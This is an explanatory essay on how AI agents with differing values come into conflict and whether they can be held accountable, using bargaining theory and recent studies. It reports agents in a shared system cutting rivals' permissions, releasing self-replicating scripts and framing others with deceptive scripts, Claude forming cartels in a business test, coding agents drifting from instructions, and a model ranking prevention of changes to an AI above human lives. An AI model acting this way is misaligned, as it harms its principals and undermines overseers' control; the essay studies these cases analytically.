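# AI agents with differing values: how they come into conflict and whether they can be held morally accountable

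## What it means for AI agents to differ in values and to answer to one another

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals by choosing actions and adjusting to their results. People use agents to answer email, book travel, write software and, in some trials, bargain for them. Most agents still deal mainly with the humans who run them, but agents with different owners have begun to interact. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* describes a mild case, in which 14 agents chatted online while their owners, technology founders and investors, had dinner in New York.

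An encounter between agents matters more when their owners want different things. In a trial that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in late September 2026, 201 of its employees swapped books through Claude agents. Half of the agents were told to negotiate ruthlessly, and the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. If one agent of each kind tries to get the same novel, the ruthless agent holds out for it, while the cooperative agent may settle for a book lower on its owner's list. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones.

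A meeting like this raises two questions. The first is why such agents would come into conflict and when that conflict leaves everyone worse off. The second is what it would take for either agent to be accountable for its conduct to the other agent or to the people on both sides.

### Agents, principals and value weights

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, though they acknowledge that the line between an AI agent and a mere AI system is not always clear. Their use of the word does not imply that a system is conscious or has moral standing.

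A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. According to Clubic, French law has had rules for this kind of relationship since 1804. Under what it calls a mandate, one person authorises another to act in their name, but only within the limits of the mandate. An AI agent is not a legal person, so these rules do not automatically apply to it. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that Anthropic has considered a partial substitute, a digitally signed document that states what the user wants and which rules the agent must follow.

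A value weight is how much one value counts against another in an agent's choices. For example, suppose an agent scores each possible deal as *u + w × f*, where *u* is how much its principal likes the book on offer, *f* is 1 if everybody ends up with a book and 0 if somebody goes without, and *w* is the weight on that shared result. If the principal rates the contested novel at 0.9 and the fallback at 0.7, and somebody will go without unless the agent gives way, then the agent gives way whenever *w* is above 0.2. A perfectly ruthless agent has a *w* of zero and never gives way. Nobody writes such a number into a language model, so an observer has to infer it from what the agent gives up, and for what.

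Value divergence is a difference in these weights between agents. Different behavior does not prove value divergence, because two agents with the same *w* will act differently if one principal detests the fallback (a difference in circumstances), or if one agent thinks there is a spare copy and nobody will go without (a difference in beliefs). Skill also affects outcomes. On a score that Anthropic computed from Claude's ranking of the books, agents told to be ruthless gained only 0.02 points over cooperative ones, while agents running on the stronger model, Opus, gained 0.12 points over agents running on the smaller Haiku. Which agents got the better books therefore depended more on their models than on their instructions.

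### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Anthropic put several agents on one computer system and told each to rewrite the same Python software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, the agents had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and had begun to fight, according to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026). *When AI Agents Clash* reports that they cut off one another's permissions and computing resources, released self-replicating scripts, and wrote deceptive scripts to frame other agents for system errors.

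This is probably not mainly a case of differing values. Anthropic had given the agents different orders, and a mistaken belief about the rivals' motives was partly to blame, since several fights ended once the agents discovered that the others were only following conflicting directives. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how agents treat their peers. Current agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with defined inputs and outputs. They have trouble when the other agent is long-lived, has its own goals, and is neither their superior nor their subordinate.

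Conflict is a failure to cooperate that arises because agents' goals differ. Hammond and colleagues define it exactly: agents whose goals are neither identical nor completely opposed are in conflict if some other outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. (Economists say that the actual outcome is then off the Pareto frontier.) Hard bargaining alone does not meet this test. If two agents want the only copy of a novel and one of them loses, there may be no other outcome that helps the loser without hurting the winner. The fight over the Python software still counts as conflict, because asking a human which language was preferred could have spared the agents the damage they did.

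Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of an older model, GPT-3.5, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Both copies aimed to clear the road, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Forty runs with a model this old are weak evidence of how often current agents would fail, but they show that agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate.

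Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms others. The standard example is a group of firms whose pricing software learns to keep prices high at customers' expense, which can happen without any developer intending it. A more recent example comes from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude formed illegal cartels there after training meant to make it resistant to hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed that training. Anderson concludes that agents that readily defer to a group may fight less but will also collude more easily. This is a plausible conjecture from a handful of incidents.

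### Accountability as a relation

Accountability has no settled definition. One review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations counted 113 different conceptions of it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) identifies a common core in the literature of several disciplines. Accountability is a relation in which one party, the account-giver, must explain its conduct to another, the account-taker, who has the right to ask for the explanation, judge the conduct and require a remedy. That right covers only a certain domain, such as the tasks that the account-taker has delegated.

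The relation plays out in three phases, which Cranefield and Oren take from the work of Schillemans. First the account-giver reports what it did. Then the two parties debate the report: the account-taker asks for more, and the account-giver answers and defends its choices. Finally the account-taker reaches a judgment and decides what should follow. Schillemans has sanctions in mind at this last stage, meaning costs that the account-taker imposes because of what the account-giver did. Gibbons, who writes about failures in public services, adds other remedies, so that there are four in all:

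- redress, which corrects the error or reaches the intended result by another route;
- sanction of the responsible party;
- compensation, in money, for the harm;
- a guarantee against repetition, through better rules, planning, training or monitoring.

Cranefield and Oren work through an invented example. After an earthquake, a delivery robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes a detour, runs into an uncharted hazard and arrives hours late, by which time the condition of the wounded has worsened. When the human operator asks for an account, the robot produces its route plan and explains that the rescue robot was blocking the direct road. It did not ask for a fresh aerial survey because its rules allowed that only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator accepts this explanation and does not punish the robot, but lowers the threshold to one hour for all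 robots (a guarantee against repetition) and sends a large drone with the supplies (redress). Later the operator also has to answer for having postponed the drones' maintenance without consulting a technician. The same party can therefore be an account-taker in one relation and an account-giver in another.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the threat of a sanction. Lindberg, a political scientist, holds that every accountability relation includes a right to sanction. Fox, writing on public institutions, calls the capacity to demand explanations "soft" accountability and reserves "hard" for cases where somebody can also sanction or compensate. The disagreement matters more for AI agents than for officials, because officials clearly have something to lose and AI agents may not.

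The process also needs somebody to notice that something went wrong. People who got a worse deal may not realize it, and then they will not ask anyone to explain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier marketplace for its employees, agents using the stronger model sold the same items for an average of $3.64 more than agents using the weaker one, but the two groups of employees rated their deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 out of 7.

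### What accountability is not

The late delivery helps to distinguish accountability from three related concepts. One is causal responsibility. The robot's detour was among the causes of the delay, but an agent can help cause something without being accountable for it. If two people meet and marry because a third passenger left the bus seat between them empty, that passenger helped to cause the marriage, and nobody will hold the passenger accountable for it.

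Legal liability attaches consequences to conduct under rules of law, and it can do so without the agent taking any part. According to IDM's *AI Agents Could Soon Be Making Deals With Each Other*, Air Canada tried in 2024 to disown wrong information from its chatbot by claiming that the bot was "responsible for its own actions", but failed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that misreads an order for ten chairs and buys one chair a thousand times. It foresees a lawsuit between the customer and the provider, who could settle the matter without involving the agent.

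Whether a party deserves blame depends on what it was able to do, what it knew and what it intended. The delivery robot caused a delay and had to account for it, but as the story is told it deserves no blame, because it followed a reasonable rule given the information it had. Demanding an account is therefore a way to find out whether a party deserves blame, and it can show that the party does not.

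### Moral agents, moral patients and what "moral" adds

A moral agent is a being that has duties and can rightly be blamed for breaking them. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it has duties. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) gives the example of a simple animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices, which makes it a patient but not an agent. Philosophers normally assume that every moral agent is also a patient. They usually also require a moral agent to be a person, and they tie personhood to free will and conscious experience. AI agents may not fit these assumptions, since a system might weigh reasons well and feel nothing. Calling a program an "agent" does not settle whether it is a moral agent, because software engineers borrowed the word with no thought of duties. Legal personhood would not settle it either, since companies and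 states are legal persons.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher Moor ranks four kinds of ethical agent. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has safeguards in its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical considerations in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

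Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed Moor's ladder in light of the European Union's AI Act, so it is still in use, but machines have advanced since Moor drew it up. In 2009 he thought that explicit ethical agents existed only in fiction. An agent that gives up a better book so that a stranger can have one is at least a candidate for that grade. To pass Moor's test, it would have to justify such choices as persuasively as a good human judge across many situations, and a book swap does not establish that it can. On responsibility, Moor held that people can treat machines below the top grade as the cause of what went wrong, and repair or reprogram them.

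Agents can therefore differ in values, and come into conflict as a result, even if no one has shown that they are moral agents. Holding them *morally* accountable requires more. Some writers see accountability as essentially a form of control, in which superiors call subordinates to account, and penalise them if necessary, to keep them in line. On that view, an agent is accountable to whoever can shut it down. Schillemans instead reports a consensus that accountability means answering to those with a "legitimate claim". An agent with administrator rights could force a weaker agent to explain itself by threatening to shut it down, yet have no legitimate claim to the explanation. If an agent deletes someone's files, the owner does have a claim, but may have no means of enforcing it. Moral accountability depends on the claim rather than on power, because it rests on what one party owes another.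 If AI agents are not moral patients, whatever is owed for wrecking an agent's work is owed to that agent's principal, not to the agent.

The turf wars show how hard it is to tell from behaviour whether AI agents are answering to one another. Some agents told the others their goals, admitted what they had done, removed their changes, agreed to stop or called in a human, according to Sostav's *ИИ-агенты могут конфликтовать при работе над общими задачами*. One wrote, as quoted by Machine, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon". Outwardly, this looks like accounting for one's actions and making amends. Whether it was anything more depends on the theory of responsibility, and Cranefield and Oren report two. On one theory, a being is responsible if it is an appropriate target of the reactive attitudes, the resentment, indignation and guilt through which people hold one another to account. The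 other requires only that the act stem from a capacity for evaluative judgment, so that others may in principle ask for its reasons. An AI agent might meet the second condition long before the first.

Three views on AI agents build on these distinctions. The first is that only humans can be morally accountable, so the people who build, deploy or instruct an agent must ultimately answer for what it does. The second is that AI agents can belong to a moral community, a group whose members owe one another duties and may demand that these be met. The third is that accountability is a procedure designers can build between agents of any nature, with rules about who may ask for an answer, who must give one and what remedy follows.

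## How different environments lead agents to weigh values differently

Two companies share a loading dock, and each uses an AI agent to schedule its forklifts. One agent routes the forklifts past workers slowly, and the other routes them past quickly. Training may have led the agents to weigh safety and speed differently. Or they may have started with the same weights, and an instruction, a stored memory or the context of the job then changed one agent's weights. Or they may weigh safety and speed identically but act differently because one of them has to deal with a wet floor.

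Training and later shifts make agents' values diverge, while a wet floor only changes their circumstances. The cause of a difference in behavior matters to anyone who wants the agents to behave alike. Mopping the floor will speed up an agent that slowed down because of the water, but an agent that learned in training to put safety far above speed will stay slow.

### The loading dock in numbers

Suppose each agent scores a plan for safety and for speed, from 0 to 10, and rates it by

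*U = w × safety + (1 − w) × speed*

where *w* is the weight on safety and lies between 0 and 1. The slow plan scores 9 for safety and 3 for speed. The fast plan scores 5 for safety and 8 for speed, but on a wet floor its safety score drops to 3.

| Weight on safety | Floor | Slow plan | Fast plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | dry | 7.2 | 5.9 | slow |
| 0.3 | dry | 4.8 | 7.1 | fast |
| 0.5 | dry | 6.0 | 6.5 | fast |
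| 0.5 | wet | 6.0 | 5.5 | slow |

On a dry floor, the slow plan scores 4 points higher than the fast one on safety and 5 points lower on speed. If *w* is the weight an agent gives to safety, the plans tie when 4*w* = 5(1 − *w*), or *w* = 5/9 (about 0.56). An agent goes slowly if its weight is above 5/9 and fast if it is below. Two agents on opposite sides of this threshold have a reason to bargain if they need the dock at the same hour.

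The last two rows of the table show one agent whose weight never changes. It takes the fast plan on a dry floor and the slow plan on a wet one. It would also take the slow plan on a dry floor if a faulty sensor reported water.

Differences in weights can also stay hidden. Agents that give safety a weight of 0.6 and 0.9 both take the slow plan, and could work together for months without any sign that they differ. They would disagree about a plan that gives up three points of speed for one point of safety, which only agents with a safety weight above 0.75 accept.

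### Inferring weights from choices

A single choice gives only a bound on *w*. An agent that takes the fast plan on the dry floor must have a weight below 5/9. If it then takes the slow plan on the wet floor, its weight must also be above 5/11, which puts the weight between about 0.45 and 0.56. Further choices narrow the range if the observer knows how the agent scores each plan.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of inference in two steps. The program first learns, from experts' comparisons, how far each action serves each value. It then starts with a trial set of weights for the values, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares how often that agent and the observed one take each action in each situation. It adjusts the weights to reduce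 the difference and repeats until the behaviour matches.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated firefighter who weighs good professional practice against saving people whatever it takes, and on simulated drivers choosing routes through part of Shanghai. For six firefighters with different values, the program recovered the weights to within 0.002. Conditions were close to ideal, because the researchers had built the firefighters to follow a weighted sum and gave the program each firefighter's complete decision rule rather than a sample of its choices. They also assumed that the relevant values were known, that all agents meant the same thing by them and that the agents chose rationally. Someone watching a commercial agent from outside can't count on any of this, and many different sets of motives can fit the same behaviour.

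Even a correct weight can be misread, because it depends on the units used to score each value. If safety is scored out of 100 instead of 10, the loading-dock plans tie at *w* = 1/9 instead of 5/9, although no agent has changed its mind. Two agents' weights are comparable only if the agents use the same scales.

A weighted sum also lets a better score on any value make up for a worse score on another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver for whom efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway, even though it scores worse on efficiency, the value the driver cares about more.

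This is why a weighted sum cannot express an absolute prohibition. Suppose a company forbids any plan that scores below 4 for safety. An agent with *w* = 0.7 rates the slow plan at 7.2, and would prefer a plan with a safety score of 3 if its speed score exceeded 17. On a scale that stops at 10 this never happens, so the agent appears to respect the ban. But if the scale is extended to account for faster forklifts or more urgent cargo, a high enough speed score will lead the agent to choose the forbidden plan. Setting *w* to 1 doesn't help much, because the agent then ignores speed even when two plans are equally safe. An absolute prohibition needs a separate rule that removes forbidden plans before the agent calculates the weighted sums.

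### Weights that come from training

AI companies write documents called model specifications, or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. The principles in these documents can conflict, and the documents often don't settle which should take priority. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examines how models fill these gaps. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user who is about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut costs by 50%. The researchers also produced versions in which the user already leans towards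 one of the values, because models can too easily give a bland answer to a neutral question.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered roughly 300,000 distinct requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus created a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and scored every answer on it. Over 220,000 requests produced a significant difference between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced substantial differences across most of the models.

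For many values, the models differed by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and technical excellence. For other values, individual models differed, but not by company. Some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers had given little thought to the values that did not vary by company.

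All this points to training, but not to a particular stage of it, because the companies differ in the text their models first learn from, the examples they later use to shape behaviour, and their specifications. The best evidence for the role of specifications comes from five OpenAI models that share one. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was itself one of the five, checked the models' answers against that specification. They faulted all five answers on 1.1% of 1,000 randomly sampled requests, and on 5.1% of 1,000 requests where the five models disagreed strongly.

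A contradiction in the specification would explain why two agents can differ in values even though the same company built both to follow the same document. Suppose someone who may be a researcher asks for information that may be dangerous. Refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions, but helping breaks a safety rule. Training then sends mixed signals, and each model develops its own way of resolving the conflict.

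Some of the measured differences probably have causes other than differing values. A model that helps the possible researcher may differ from the others only in believing that the person is honest. In other cases the cause lay outside the model. Claude 4 Opus ran behind a separate filter against biological weapons, which blocked harmless requests, such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Someone who counted refusals would mistake the filter's blocks for the model giving more weight to safety.

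The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the numbers are also not estimates of how often models disagree in ordinary use. Claude 4 Opus wrote some of the requests, answered all of them and scored the answers, which could have biased the results. The models only wrote replies, so the study doesn't show that an agent with tools and a job to finish would act on the same priorities.

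### Weights that shift during use

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models, from a small Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices in five contexts: as a bare question, and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The instructions named the task but never asked the model to play a different character. The models made over 1.2 million choices in all. In one of the two main experiments, the models compared 50 outcomes, including a death averted in one of seven regions of the world, a sum of money and an AI avoiding shutdown.

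The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two contexts, where 1 means an identical order. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6's exchange rates varied the most, with a median ratio of 3.68. When it was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video-blog script, and for none in the other three contexts.

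The loading dock example illustrates how much such a shift could matter. An agent with *w* = 0.7 will give up 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points of speed for one point of safety. Dividing that rate by 2.47, the gap between the two most distant of the five contexts, lowers it to about 0.94. This corresponds to a weight of 0.49, so the agent switches to the fast plan. Dividing by 1.55, the typical gap between two contexts, lowers the weight only to 0.60, and the agent keeps the slow plan. The study did not measure safety against speed, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

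In the other experiment, in which the models compared countries, changing the context significantly altered the larger Llama model's choices in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the setting that controls randomness did so in 5%, so chance does not explain the result. It remains unclear whether the context changed the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expected. Trhlik and colleagues respond that their finding holds whatever the cause. They are right if the aim is to predict what a model will choose, but the finding does not show that the model weighed its values differently, because a new guess about the user is a change in belief.

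Agents that work for a long time can also drift, or gradually depart from the goal they were given. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on twelve tasks in a row under a standing instruction that put one value above another, such as security above convenience or useful data above privacy. In some runs, comments in the existing code argued for the opposite value. A few read like tips from a colleague, and others like notices from outside auditors. The study covered three models and three pairs of values, with ten runs for each combination.

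GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 were much quicker to abandon an instruction that went against privacy or security than one that favoured them. In the clearest case, GPT-5 mini was told to put efficiency first and complied initially, but with comments favouring security, it was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite tendency on privacy, abandoning an instruction to protect it when exposed to comments in favour of more useful data. The same workplace, with comments on both sides, could therefore make two agents' priorities differ more than they did at the start.

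The weights may not have changed in these results. A comment that says auditors have flagged a serious privacy breach is evidence about consequences, and an agent that believes it might reasonably protect privacy more with the same *w* as before. The comment would then work like the wet floor. But comments in favour of utility and convenience also made factual claims, and they moved GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 much less. Either these agents found warnings about security more believable, or they already put more weight on security and privacy than the instruction allowed. I suspect both played a part, and Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to separate causes.

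Newer models resist this kind of pressure better in a simpler setting. In 2025, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in a *Technical Report* on goal drift, found that every agent they tested drifted more when the task was long and the surroundings pushed towards a competing goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated their stock-trading simulation, in which an agent has to maximise profit while messages urge it to cut emissions instead. They measure drift as

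*drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / T*

where *A* is the money in stocks that serve the goal, *B* the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and *T* the total. An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, and all the newer models stayed at about zero.

The newer models did worse when they inherited another model's work. Menon and colleagues had them take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from the goal, giving them its portfolio and message history. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

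Part of this looks like inertia rather than a change of values. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but never sold the wrong ones. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal only when the instructions made clear that the budget included existing holdings. The effect also depended heavily on the setting, as a version of the experiment in a simulated emergency room showed. Still, when an agent copies its predecessor's choices, it will look to others as if it had copied the predecessor's values too.

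Agents that share a memory might spread such shifts more widely, but there is less evidence for this. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists context that spreads from one agent to another among 193 threats. An expert reviewed the list, which came from prompting a generative model rather than from measuring deployed agents.

### The case for convergence

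There is also evidence that models grow more alike as they improve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From the choices they estimated how much each model values each outcome. Their method gives every outcome an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*, and assumes that a model picks *x* over *y* with probability

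*P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and *x* leads by 1, the model picks *x* about 76% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared the full lists of utilities from different models. The better two models did on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the more similar their utilities were, even across model families. They suggest this is because all large models learn from much the same text. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, and it gives reason to expect agents from rival companies to have much in common.

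How reassuring this is depends on which choices the agents face. Similarity is measured as the cosine of the angle between two lists of utilities, which gives the most weight to outcomes with very large utilities. Two models that agree about nuclear war can therefore score as similar while disagreeing about many smaller things. A single model shows the same pattern across contexts, since its overall ranking stays nearly fixed while its exchange rates more than double. Most pairs of outcomes are not close in value, and nearly all models agree on which is better. But agents at a loading dock face a close choice, and a modest difference in weights is enough to reverse their decision.

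Convergence is also only the default, and training can change a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. A company that wants its agents to value speed more than its competitors' agents do can presumably train for that too. Agents can also share bad values. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, an exchange rate that would still be wrong if other models shared it.

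Another argument for convergence is based on how systems learn rather than on shared data. In a lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Railton points out that neural networks for vision came to work much as human vision does, though nobody told them how to identify objects. Their first layers detect edges, the next layers combinations of edges, and later layers more complex features. He uses this as an analogy for how artificial systems might become sensitive to morally relevant features such as harm and fairness without being conscious or moral agents.

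The analogy better supports convergence in what agents notice than in how they weigh it. Vision networks learn from images of one physical world, and there is usually a right answer about where an object ends. Agents might similarly come to notice the same wet floor, nearby people and late delivery at the loading dock. That would bring their safety and speed scores closer together, but it would not by itself bring *w* closer together, because agents who agree that a plan is dangerous can still disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to avoid the danger.

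Railton also thinks that a trustworthy system needs some independence from its surroundings. He compares it to a child, who without any autonomy would pick up whatever is in the environment. By the age of three or four, he says, children will refuse an adult's instruction to harm someone or treat them unfairly. The models that continued GPT-4o-mini's mistakes lacked this independence. But independence makes agents more stable without making them more alike, so an agent that firmly gives a value unusual weight will continue to differ from the others.

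### How sharing varies between human societies

People have the same biology and many of the same moral concerns, but their ways of life lead them to share differently. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported on economic games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the main game, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the division or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon mostly in family groups, to 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation beyond the family.

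These offers may reflect self-interest as well as the weight proposers gave to fairness. A proposer who expects the other player to reject a small share has a selfish reason to offer a large one. The Machiguenga almost never rejected low offers, so their proposers risked little by making them. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, players sometimes rejected even offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. The same division of money therefore had different consequences in different places, just as the same forklift plan does on a wet floor and a dry one.

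Context also mattered. The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, contributed generously in a game about giving to a common pot. They recognised it as *harambee*, their practice of collecting money for projects such as a village school. The experimenters had not mentioned schools, so the players supplied that context from their own lives, whereas an AI agent usually gets its context from whoever deploys it.

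## When differing values lead to conflict and when agents can settle

Agents that weigh values differently can often still make a deal. Suppose the two agents at the loading dock have to agree on one plan for all the forklifts. One agent gives safety a weight of 0.7 and prefers the slow plan, and the other gives it 0.3 and prefers the fast one. If they fail to agree, the dock stands idle for the morning, which each rates at 3. Economists use the term "disagreement point" for what each agent gets without a deal.

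Both agents prefer either plan to an idle dock, so they could settle on either one. A compromise may be better still. Suppose a middle plan sends the forklifts slowly past the workers and quickly everywhere else, and scores 7.5 for safety and 6 for speed. The safety-minded agent rates it 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.05, only slightly below its favourite plan. The speed-minded agent rates it 0.3 × 7.5 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.45.

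### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among such deals. An agent's gain from a plan is its rating of the plan minus its disagreement value, and the rule selects the plan with the highest product of the two agents' gains.

| Plan | Safety-minded agent | Speed-minded agent | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 × 1.8 = 7.56 |
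| Middle | 7.05 | 6.45 | 4.05 × 3.45 = 13.97 |
| Fast | 5.9 | 7.1 | 2.9 × 4.1 = 11.89 |

The middle plan wins. Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions at once. It never picks an outcome when another would be better for one agent and no worse for the other. It treats the agents alike if their positions are alike. It gives the same answer whatever units each agent uses for its ratings, and dropping an option that it would not have picked makes no difference. (The proof assumes that the agents can also draw lots between outcomes. At the dock, no lottery improves on the middle plan.)

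The condition about units matters because different agents' ratings have no common scale. If the safety-minded agent rated plans out of 1,000 and the other still rated them out of 10, the slow plan would have the highest total, 724.8 against 711.45 for the middle plan. The middle plan would still have the highest product, because the change of scale multiplies all three products by 100.

Differing weights can even make a deal easier, since each agent can give way where it cares less. Suppose the agents set speeds separately for a pedestrian crossing and a rear yard. Slowing down at the crossing gains 4 points of safety and loses 2 of speed, and slowing down in the yard gains 2 and loses 3. Compared with going fast everywhere, the safety-minded agent values a slow crossing at +2.2 and a slow yard at +0.5, while the speed-minded agent values them at −0.2 and −1.5. If they alternate between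 going slowly everywhere one day and fast everywhere the next, they average +1.35 and −0.85. If they go slowly at the crossing and fast in the yard every day, they get +2.2 and −0.2, which is better for both.

The Nash solution also depends on the agents' alternatives. Suppose both agents' values stay the same, but the speed-minded agent's company rents a second dock, which raises the agent's disagreement value from 3 to 5. The agent now refuses the slow plan, and of the other two plans, the fast one has the higher product, 6.09 against 5.87. An agent that accepts the Nash solution therefore accepts any inequality in the alternatives the two sides started with.

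Sometimes no deal is possible. If the safety-minded agent also finds an alternative worth 7.1, it will accept only the slow plan, which the other agent refuses, so the two do not work together. Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, this is not conflict, because no available plan would have helped one agent without hurting the other. Absolute prohibitions can also prevent a deal. If a company forbids any plan that scores below 8 for safety, its agent can offer only the slow plan, so the agents cannot settle on the middle plan.

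### Why capable agents may still fight

If compromises are usually available, it is puzzling that competent agents would ever fight. Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that war destroys lives and resources, so both sides would always have been better off reaching the same final result without fighting. An explanation of war must therefore show what kept two states from finding a settlement that both preferred. It does not suffice that they want the same territory, or that each expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon rejects the familiar appeal to anarchy for the same reason. Without a world government, nothing stops states from fighting, but that does not by itself explain why they would fight rather than settle.

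Differing values give AI agents something to disagree about, but something else has to turn the disagreement into conflict. Fearon considers three possible causes: private information that a side has reason to misrepresent, an inability to commit to a deal, and goods that cannot be divided.

The first case involves private information. Agents A and B both want the same ten hours of dock time, and only B knows whether it is strong or weak. Each would lose the equivalent of one hour by fighting. A strong B would win half of the hours on average, so fighting is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to it, and it accepts no less than 4. A weak B would win only a fifth on average, so fighting is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and it accepts anything from 1 upwards. A makes a single offer, which B can take or refuse.

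If A knew B's strength, they would not fight. A would offer a strong B 4 hours and keep 6, whereas a fight would leave A with 4. A would offer a weak B 1 hour and keep 9, whereas a fight would leave A with 7. Either way, settling saves the two hours that A and B would together lose by fighting.

Now suppose A knows only that B is strong with probability 0.4. If A offers 4, B accepts whatever its strength, and A keeps 6. If A offers 1, a weak B accepts and A keeps 9, but a strong B fights and A gets 4. On average A gets

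*0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7*

which is more than 6. So A offers 1, and they fight 40% of the time. Neither agent has miscalculated or acted out of malice, yet on average they waste 0.8 hours.

If B announces that it is strong, A has no reason to believe it, because a weak B would gain three hours by making the same announcement and being believed. A would be more careful if B were more likely to be strong, and above a probability of 0.6 it would prefer to offer 4. A would also be more careful if fighting did more damage. If each side lost 3 hours in a fight, a strong B would settle for 2, and A would make that offer and keep 8, since the gamble would bring it only 6.8 on average. This is a reason to worry about conflict between software agents, which may lose little when bargaining breaks down and so can risk it more often. Revoking a rival's permissions, for example, does far less damage than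 a war.

Value weights and alternatives are private information too. At the dock, a speed-minded agent whose alternative is worth 3 can claim that it is worth 5. If the other agent believes this and follows Nash's rule, they adopt the fast plan instead of the middle one, and the bluffer gains 0.65. But if the safety-minded agent also bluffs and claims an alternative worth 7.1, no plan seems acceptable to both, and the dock stands idle even though any of the three plans would have been better for both.

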